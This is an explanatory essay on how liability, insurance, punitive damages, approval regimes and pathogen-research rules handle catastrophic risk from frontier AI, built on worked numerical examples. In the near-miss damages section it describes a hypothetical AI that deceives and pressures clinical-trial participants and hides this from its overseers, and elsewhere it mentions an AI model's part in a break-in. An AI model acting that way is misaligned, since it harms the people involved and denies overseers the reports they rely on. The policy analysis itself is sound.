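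A developer can also escape liability in several ways. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if the victim finds out, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen what the thief would do. Harm that crosses borders is even harder to bring to court. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, and the case raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws applied, even though it involved only one victim and one known chatbot. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the company in the example would expect to lose half as much and would accept a risk of 1 in 2,500.

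Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator would have few to supervise. In the example, raising the company's spending on care from $39 million to $69 million benefits society by $160 million on average, after subtracting the cost of the extra care, so supervision that achieved this could be expensive and still be worthwhile.

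Shavell concludes that liability suits typical accidents, but that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. AI can cause both kinds of harm. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the loss was 812 Canadian dollars, the customer knew whom to sue, and the airline could easily pay. Liability works well in such cases. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, inability to pay and the chance of escaping a suit are both strong arguments for regulation, and neither of the other two considerations favours liability by much. Supporters of liability have therefore looked for ways to make companies act as if they could pay.

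### Can insurance supply the missing money?

One remedy is to make companies buy insurance. Suppose the company in the example had to insure against the full trillion dollars of harm, and the insurer could see how careful the company was. The premium would be p(x)H, so the company would again minimise x + p(x)H and spend 69 million dollars on care.

But if the insurer cannot see the company's precautions, it charges the same premium no matter how much the company spends on them. The insurer also pays for any accident, so the company spends nothing, and the risk rises to 1 in 100, 50 times the risk without insurance. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else will pay. For this reason, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe care but can do harm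 when they cannot.

Companies will not voluntarily buy enough insurance to cover the full harm. A company with 50 billion dollars that caused 1 trillion dollars of harm could not pay the other 950 billion, so 95 percent of a fair premium would cover losses it would not otherwise bear.

The company could not find an insurer to cover such a harm either. Adding OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover to the company's $50 billion would lower the risk in the example only from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 5,030. Many insurers are cutting back cover even for ordinary AI risks. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and a single faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Ordinary insurance relies on losses being mostly independent,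 so that the premiums of customers who have no accident pay for those who do.

Anthropic similarly warned its investors that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive adds little protection unless it passes the risk on to outside insurers, because otherwise the parent still pays for losses with its own money.

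Investors could supply some of the money instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Safer developers would pay less interest. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million at first, and that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Five billion dollars would cover half a percent of a trillion-dollar harm.

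Weil accepts that private insurance cannot cover the worst cases. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has little financial reason to price in a trillion-dollar risk. He would make developers insure the harms that private capital can cover, and he argues that the same precautions would often prevent larger ones. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. Similar failures could lead to something much worse, so an insurer that demanded better containment would reduce both risks. But some precautions prevent only the smaller harms. A developer could eliminate most claims about bad medical advice without making its model any less useful to someone designing a pathogen.

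### When do insurers make an industry safer?

Insurers have sometimes acted as effective private regulators. In 1894, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when electrical faults burned buildings down. At other times, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses economic theory and past cases to explain the difference. Insurance lowers risk only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions make the company more careful by a larger amount than being covered makes it less careful. Insurance can help most when other pressures on the company are weak. Trout finds this is especially true of catastrophes that hurt bystanders, who, unlike customers, cannot punish the company by no longer buying its product. Whether insurers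 reduce the risk in such cases depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised.

On these criteria, Trout finds that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer. Developers are racing for market share and have too little reason to pay for safety research, because rivals share its benefits. Their founders may also be overconfident. But Trout expects the insurance market to do little about these problems unless governments intervene. The article recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, bars pure captives, and encourages the creation of a single specialised insurer, which would have no rivals to undercut it with laxer terms. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers.

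This is a prediction, since no such insurer exists for AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though the company did not fund the research. A mutual owned by a few developers could not pay a trillion dollars either. It could inspect its members and refuse to cover careless ones, but the worst outcomes would still have little effect on its finances.

### Requiring companies to have more to lose

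A government can also require a company to have a minimum amount of assets before doing dangerous work. Unlike insurance, this does not weaken the company's reasons to be careful, because its own money stays at stake. In the example, a minimum of $368 billion combined with a negligence rule would lead every permitted company to take full care.

Requiring companies to hold assets equal to the harm they could cause would also shut out almost everyone. A project worth 200 million dollars that costs society 79 million should go ahead, but the rule would stop a company with 50 billion dollars from doing it, however careful the company was. For this reason, Shavell proves, the best minimum is always lower than the harm, so some underdeterrence remains. Companies can also shield their assets, for example by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

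Courts can make a parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary. This helps if the parent is rich and controls the work, but the assets available to pay damages are still limited to the value of the whole group. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since people who have little money to lose may still fear prison. He thinks a combination of imperfect remedies would probably work best.

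### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay before the catastrophe, while they still can. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, payments beyond the victims' losses. Under his proposal, courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, or 10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars, so each participant would receive another 20 million in punitive damages.

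An award of $2 billion is the right size only if every such deployment leads to a successful suit. If only one in ten does, the same arithmetic as for ordinary fines means the award must be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay $2 billion per deployment. In general, the right award is the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of successful near-miss suits per catastrophe. With one successful suit per ten deployments and one catastrophe per 500, there are 50 suits per catastrophe, and $1 trillion divided by 50 is $20 billion. A company with $50 billion cannot pay the near-miss damages either unless there are at least about 20 successful suits per catastrophe.

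Weil acknowledges that his proposal does not work well if warning shots are rare. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes awarding large punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Courts could then reward better containment more than a quick fix for one kind of embarrassing failure, if they could tell the two apart.

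The jury also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it puts the chance at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before a failure has revealed anything about the system. That is a fair reply, but a jury may still learn little about the odds of a trillion-dollar disaster from one deceptive clinical trial.

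American law would have to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. They are wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but would prefer legislatures to do it, because companies could then learn the rules before the first case. A regulator could also penalise near misses without waiting for someone to be injured and sue.

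Stricter liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that if insurers charged the public much more to cover injuries caused by AI, potential victims could lose more in higher premiums than they gained in safety.

### What the United States does about nuclear reactors

American law has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Act provides money for victims and limits what the industry has to pay. Congress has extended it several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

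The owner of each plant has to buy 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system share the excess equally, up to about 158 million dollars per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' shared payments provide 15.5 billion dollars, and a 5 percent surcharge on the shared payments could bring the total to about 16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That total is the cap on the industry's liability for an accident at one reactor. If the damage exceeds that cap, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

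This system makes it much easier for victims to collect compensation. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about 71 million dollars in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (updated July 2025).

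No American accident has used the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. It could pay slowly, because each reactor's owner owes at most 24.7 million dollars a year, so contributing the full 158 million would take more than six years. It might also be too small. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be about 48 billion.

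The system is weaker as a deterrent. Suppose an accident at one reactor does 10 billion dollars of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first 500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors share the other 9.5 billion, or 100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same share as the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away. The owner of the failed reactor also loses it and has to clean up the site. Those losses are good reasons to be careful, but they do not grow with the damage to everyone else. Critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy for this reason, while supporters value the certainty that victims will receive some money quickly.

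In 2024, Weil rejected Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argued that limiting liability does less damage for nuclear reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, than it would for AI, because nobody could yet write rules that ensure AI is safe. By 2026, he was proposing to borrow one part of it, under which all frontier developers would share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar layered system for catastrophic AI losses, but notes that Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors at known sites, monitored by a single agency, whereas thousands of businesses use AI models.

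Sharing costs among the developers alone would be simpler, because there are few of them. Five developers with 50 billion dollars each could together pay victims 250 billion. But the developer that caused the disaster would still lose at most 50 billion, so by itself the scheme would not make it spend more than 39 million on care. Any further care would have to come from pressure by the other four, who would now have a reason to watch their rival. They could watch it only if it let them see how it worked, which competitors rarely do.

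Besides Price-Anderson, American reactor safety relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides who may build and operate a reactor. Shavell notes that requiring a company to take precautions before it starts can directly solve the problem of weak incentives. In the example, a regulator who could make the company spend $69 million on care would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000, whatever the company's assets. The company would still not pay for all of the remaining expected harm, so it might take on a few too many projects. The regulator would also have to know which precautions the $69 million should buy.

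## When should an activity need permission before it starts?

A regulator who knows which precautions a project needs can stop it from starting until the operator has taken them. Nuclear regulators do this with reactors, and drug regulators with new medicines. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI rules modelled on aviation, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill on AI auditing.

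A permission requirement changes who has to produce the evidence. Ordinarily, a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, and an official who wants to stop a project has to show that it is dangerous. If the project needs permission, the company has to show that the project is safe. This matters most when nobody has much evidence either way, because the project then goes ahead unless it needs permission.

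The check also comes before the harm, so it can work even if the company could never pay for a disaster. Starting without permission is an offence even if nothing goes wrong, so the state can punish it while the violator is still solvent. Suppose the company with $50 billion could save $69 million by skipping the required precautions and starting without permission, and inspectors would catch it half the time. A fine of more than $138 million would deter the company, which could easily pay it.

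*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to companies racing to build very capable AI. It proposes that a developer set aside a large sum before deployment and lose it for an early violation, such as deploying an unsafe system without an independent safety certificate.

### The approval rule

Suppose an official thinks a project has probability q of being dangerous. A dangerous project will do harm H, and a safe one will bring benefit B. Approving the project gives society (1 − q)B − qH on average, while refusing it gives zero, so the official should approve it only if q is less than B/(B + H).

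| Harm if dangerous | Highest tolerable q for a benefit of $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 11 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 101 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,001 |
| $16 trillion | 1 in 16,001 |

When the harm is much larger than the benefit, making the harm ten times larger cuts the tolerable probability to about a tenth. A company with $50 billion, deciding for itself, would count only the $50 billion it could lose. If it received the whole $1 billion benefit, it would go ahead whenever q, the probability of harm, was below 1 in 51. For a $1 trillion harm, that limit is almost 20 times the probability society should tolerate.

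The rule treats a dangerous project as certain to do harm. If the chance of harm is only one in a hundred, the official should use a hundredth of H. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more tests. The official must count in B any lives lost because refusal delays a cure.

Estimating q is the hard part. A new technology has no long record of safe projects, so officials have to rely on tests.

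### What can an imperfect test achieve?

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 applications, 10 of them for dangerous projects, and uses a test that is right 95 percent of the time for both safe and dangerous projects. On average, it would refuse 9.5 of the dangerous projects and 5 percent of the 9,990 safe ones, or about 500. About 98 percent of its refusals would therefore be false alarms.

The test also lets through some dangerous projects (false clearances). This happens an average of once every two rounds of 10,000 applications each, and the chance of at least one false clearance in any given round is 40 percent.

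Whether this is a good result depends on the stakes. If each safe project is worth $1 billion and each dangerous one would do $1 trillion of harm, approving everything would cost society $10 billion on average, so without a test the regulator should refuse everything. With the test, the regulator can approve about 9,490 safe projects. After subtracting $500 billion for the expected harm from dangerous projects cleared by mistake, society gains about $9 trillion. The 500 applicants wrongly refused will still complain, with good reason, because their projects were safe.

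The approval rule also shows when the test is too weak to use. About 1 in 54 projects that fail the test is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 19,000 that pass. A regulator should therefore refuse projects that fail only if the harm is more than about 53 times the benefit, and approve those that pass only if it is less than about 19,000 times the benefit. If the harm is greater than that, passing a 95 percent test isn't enough to justify approval, and the regulator needs a better test or a ban.

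### Would a second reviewer help?

A second review can reduce either kind of error, but at the expense of the other. These are the average results for the same 10,000 applications, if two reviewers are each right 95 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 500 | 0.5 |
| Refuse if either reviewer finds danger | 974 | 0.025 |
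| Refuse only if both reviewers find danger | 25 | 0.975 |

Requiring two clearances cuts false clearances to one in 40 rounds but nearly doubles false alarms. That is usually a good trade when the activity could cause a catastrophe. Allowing only rejected applicants to appeal has the opposite effect, because a project then needs just one favourable verdict. Most of the safe projects that were rejected get approved on appeal, but the number of dangerous projects approved nearly doubles.

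The gain from requiring two clearances depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, a false clearance happens about once in four rounds instead of once in 40. The second review then halves the risk instead of dividing it by 20.

In AI, reviewers are often far from independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually decide whether to invite an outside evaluator, and often choose and pay the evaluator too. Some developers have restricted evaluators' access to information about their models or given them very little time. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff, so even an honest evaluator can miss the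 same things as the company.

An investigator's independence can also depend on whose equipment it uses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on state senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A flaw common to that family could have affected both the incident and the investigation, though this doesn't show that METR reached a wrong conclusion.

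Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators from a common fund to separate payment from the choice of evaluator. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information. This safeguard works only if the regulator treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse permission.

### When should permission and liability be combined?

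Permission is unnecessary for most everyday risks. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No authority would know much about that particular tree, the man can probably pay for the damage, and it is clear who did it.

Shavell's model concerns cases where neither regulation nor liability works perfectly. Each company knows how much harm an accident of its own would do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies, so it has to set one standard of care that every company must meet before it may operate. Liability makes the more dangerous companies take more care, but only up to a point, because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

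In his numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires a company to spend $86.12 on care. That amount is right for a company that would do the average harm of $55,000, but too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. When companies are also liable, the best standard depends on how well liability works.

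| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Best standard alongside liability | Companies whose care the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the top two rows, the regulator can set a lower standard because the more dangerous companies exceed it anyway, for fear of being sued. This spares safe companies precautions they don't need. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

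A catastrophe resembles the case in the bottom row. If a regulator lowered the standard from $69 million to $50 million, expecting the courts to make up the difference, the company with $50 billion would spend only the required $50 million, because liability alone would lead it to spend just $39 million.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also found that liability and regulation can work better together, but for a different reason. In its model, companies can pay damages and victims always sue, but a company doesn't know how much care a court will later consider reasonable.

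Suppose a company is almost certain that the court will require $69 million of care. Spending $70 million instead of $68 million then takes it from almost certainly negligent to almost certainly not negligent, so it will tend to spend slightly too much. If it thinks the court could require anything from nothing to $140 million, the same $2 million lowers its chance of being found negligent by only 1.4 percentage points, so it may spend too little. In the working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of a technology new enough to create this much uncertainty.

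In this model, a minimum standard set in advance always makes companies take more care, so it helps when they would otherwise take too little and does harm when they would take too much. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because uncertainty about the court pushes companies above the minimum. If no lawsuit over a harm could succeed, Kolstad and colleagues would instead rely on regulation alone and set the minimum at the ideal level. One of their examples is a harm so new that its consequences are unclear, but people suspect they could be catastrophic.

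*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later showed that the argument needed one further, mild assumption. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) found that negligence liability alone is also inefficient when victims can affect their exposure to a risk and no payment can fully compensate them, as when they die.

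When an activity could cause a catastrophe, the permission standard has to be high enough to work without help from the courts. Liability is still useful because the same company can also cause smaller harms that it can pay for, and because the regulator may have set the standard too low.

### Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

Companies that have to satisfy a regulator sometimes ask for a safe harbour in return, meaning that compliance would protect them from lawsuits. American law generally does not give them this protection. Courts treat regulatory standards as minimums, so a company that met them can still lose a negligence case.

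*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes the economic case for a safe harbour. Courts make mistakes, so a company with a safe product may decide not to sell it because it could still lose a lawsuit. This is a real loss when society would have gained much more from the product than the company would, as can happen with a new vaccine. A regulator who examines the product beforehand and finds it safe can prevent that loss by limiting the company's liability, provided the regulator is good enough at telling safe products from unsafe ones.

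How far to limit liability depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. Schwartzstein and Shleifer support complete protection from liability if the activity would be worth having even when an unsafe company took no precautions. Otherwise, they would reduce, but not eliminate, the damages that compliant companies pay. They think drugs and vaccines may pass this test but airline maintenance does not. The US Supreme Court uses a different rule, based on legal rather than economic grounds. Federal approval blocks injury suits over medical devices (*Riegel v Medtronic*) but not over drugs (*Wyeth v Levine*).

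In the trillion-dollar example, the expected harm without precautions is $10 billion. Under Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, complete protection from liability would make sense only if the project were worth more than that to society, as some AI projects might be. But that model leaves out the judgment-proof problem, which already makes liability for a catastrophe too weak, so there is less reason to weaken it further.

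A safe harbour can increase the expected harm if the regulator underestimates the danger. Suppose the regulator requires only $10 million of care. A company that is still liable will spend $39 million anyway, which keeps the expected harm to $200 million. A company with complete protection will spend only the $10 million, which raises the risk to about 1 in 270 and the expected harm to $3.7 billion. If the regulator had correctly required $69 million, the safe harbour would not have changed the company's precautions, but victims of an accident would still have lost their claim to the company's $50 billion.

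A protected company also has less reason to act on dangers its engineers discover after approval, because fixing them costs money and leaving them unfixed creates no liability.

Several American bills have offered AI developers some version of this protection. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against injury and property claims unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The committee's July 2026 description of the bill includes no such defence. Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law the governor signed in September sets up a voluntary verification framework. Connecticut's pilot programme offers a milder benefit, letting companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

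An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that it would have protected developers from liability when their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

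Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument gives SB 3444 little support, because the argument relies on a regulator checking which companies are safe, and publishing a plan involves no such check. The bill's protection would also have covered harms between $1 billion and $50 billion. The company in the example could pay for harms of that size, so liability can still deter them.

### How permission schemes fail

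A review can't stop a project that nobody submits. Many schemes let applicants decide whether their own work needs review, as rules on pathogen research often do. Suppose that three of the ten dangerous projects in the screening example stay out of the system because their owners classify them as harmless. Those three go ahead, and the test misses an average of 0.35 of the other seven, so 3.35 dangerous projects get through instead of 0.5. Even a perfect test would miss the three that were never submitted. Some owners may sincerely believe their work is harmless, but all of them save time and money by classifying it that way.

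Regulators may also depend on the companies they regulate for information. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's auditor general asked for data about an automated unemployment benefits system. The agency that ran it relied on an outside contractor to handle such requests and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data. If poor information lowered the test's accuracy in the screening example from 95 to 80 percent, the regulator would stop about 2,000 safe projects and approve two dangerous ones in each round.

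Expertise takes time to build. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups opposing a related California bill wrote that the system for auditing AI was "virtually non-existent". They were arguing against compulsory audits, but people who want a licensing system have made a similar point. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged governments to consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommended preparatory steps they should take before applying it.

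Even a well-informed regulator may come to serve the industry instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies they review, or hear only from those companies. Large companies may also welcome strict licensing because it keeps out smaller rivals, so a captured regulator could be too lenient with established companies and too strict with new ones. Officials who fear blame will instead refuse too many projects, because the public will remember who approved a disaster but rarely learns what it lost when an official refused a safe project.

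To limit delays, a law may give the regulator a deadline and treat silence as consent. If the regulator in the screening example can review only 8,000 of the 10,000 applications in time, the other 2,000 projects go ahead untested. On average, two of those are dangerous. Including the dangerous projects that the test misses, an average of 2.4 go ahead per round, nearly five times as many as when every application is reviewed. Treating silence as refusal avoids this, but delays about 2,000 safe projects because the regulator has too few staff. Where the harm could be irreversible, it is better to accept the delay and hire more reviewers. An applicant can also exploit a deadline by sending a large amount of material shortly before it expires.

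Finally, some activities fall outside the scheme. A rule that requires permission to release an AI model does not cover a model that its developer uses only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A permission rule could cover such models by applying to training or internal use as well as release. It would still not cover developers in other countries. Permission rules also fail to stop people who ignore them, such as a terrorist who has stolen a pathogen.

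## What has oversight of dual-use research shown about prevention?

Since 2011, the United States has repeatedly changed which pathogen experiments may go ahead. These experiments are dual-use research, which is done for useful ends but whose results or products could also cause serious harm. Most of the debate concerns gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Many of these are harmless, but a small number could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects. An escape of such a pathogen might be irreversible.

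### From the ferret experiments to the suspensions of 2025

In 2011, scientists announced that two teams had modified H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. The natural virus sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. The studies, published in 2012, identified mutations that could let the virus become airborne in nature, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The same information might help somebody make such a virus deliberately.

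Flu researchers voluntarily stopped H5N1 work until January 2013. The next month, the US government published new policies for research on certain pathogens and toxins, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. These policies could govern later experiments, but the ferret experiments were finished and the virus already existed.

In autumn 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review. Before funding a project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, the department would weigh the project's risks and benefits and check whether the researchers could do the work safely.

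The review applied only to government-funded research. In 2022, Boston University scientists drew criticism for combining parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. University officials said the rules did not cover the study because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

A policy that followed in May 2024 covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky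 projects. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that the policy placed substantial new burdens on its members.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and the White House science office to write a replacement policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, suspended projects that summer. According to a University of Maine message to staff, the Department of Agriculture also told its researchers to identify any such work.

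About 40 projects stopped, roughly half on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. They were still on hold when the replacement policy came out in July 2026.

### How the 2026 policy works

The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, issued by the United States Government (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it passes two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

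1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
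7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Mirror organisms would consist of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural life. Nobody has made one yet, but some scientists fear that such organisms could threaten every living thing.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Both tests apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move to judging research by its potential consequences.

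Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher has to decide whether the proposed work meets or might meet the definition, and sign an attestation saying so. The university or company then certifies that the application is truthful. If the work might meet the definition, the researcher also has to prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a review panel at the same institution. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project.

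The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for dangerous work that researchers and institutions have missed. It sends uncertain cases, which the policy calls potential dangerous gain-of-function research, to a single independent review body for the whole government. Before the agency refers a case, the researcher and the institution must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it no longer counts as prohibited, since a prohibited experiment is not allowed even with safety precautions.

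The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency then decides. A missed deadline does not count as approval. Agencies can ask for a review within 30 days in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

After funding begins, the institution's panel reviews each approved project at least once a year. If any federally funded project turns out to fall under the ban, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The policy penalises researchers for failing to recognise and report the problem, not for the surprising result itself, so honest researchers have a reason to speak up. Halting the work prevents further experiments, but the modified agent may already exist, in which case somebody has to store or destroy it safely.

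The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of the signed statements each year that say a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. A violator can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

### Would the audits deter a false attestation?

Permission schemes have a familiar weakness, which is that a review can't stop a project nobody submits. The audits address this weakness, but whether they deter anyone depends on the expected penalty.

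Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal funding and would lose five years of it, or $5 million, if an auditor caught it lying. The expected penalty is $5 million multiplied by the chance of an audit and by the chance that the auditor recognises the lie.

| Share of negative attestations audited | Auditor always spots the lie | Auditor spots half of lies | Auditor spots one lie in ten |
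|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.25 million | $625,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

If a prohibited project is worth $2 million to the laboratory, even the top left figure is too small to deter it. At a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million. The policy caps the review body's audits at 25 percent and sets no minimum, so the lower rows are also possible.

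Two other provisions make the penalty larger. Institutions must accept that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act. Under that Act, a recipient who knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost. If a court treated the whole $2 million grant as the loss, the total penalty would rise to $11 million and the expected penalty to $2.75 million, enough to deter the laboratory. If the auditor spots only half of lies, the expected penalty falls to about $1.4 million, which is too little to deter it. But the Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so a laboratory that lies also risks a lawsuit from its own staff.

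The second provision allows agencies to treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. For a university with $500 million a year in federal life sciences funding, a five-year ban would cost $2.5 billion. Even a small chance of losing that much gives the university a strong reason to check what its scientists sign. Officials might hesitate to impose such a penalty, though, since it would also stop the work of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

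Deterrence matters because the audits would miss most false attestations. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations in a year and ten were false, an audit of a quarter of them would include two or three of the ten on average. The auditing body would have to do 2,500 audits, or about ten every working day, while also reviewing other projects. A researcher who lied on five applications would have a 76 percent chance of being audited at least once, but some of the experiments could be over by then.

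A threat of punishment also does little to prevent honest mistakes. The prospect of losing five years of funding may make people read the definition more carefully, but this helps only if careful readers agree on what it means.

### What the policy leaves out

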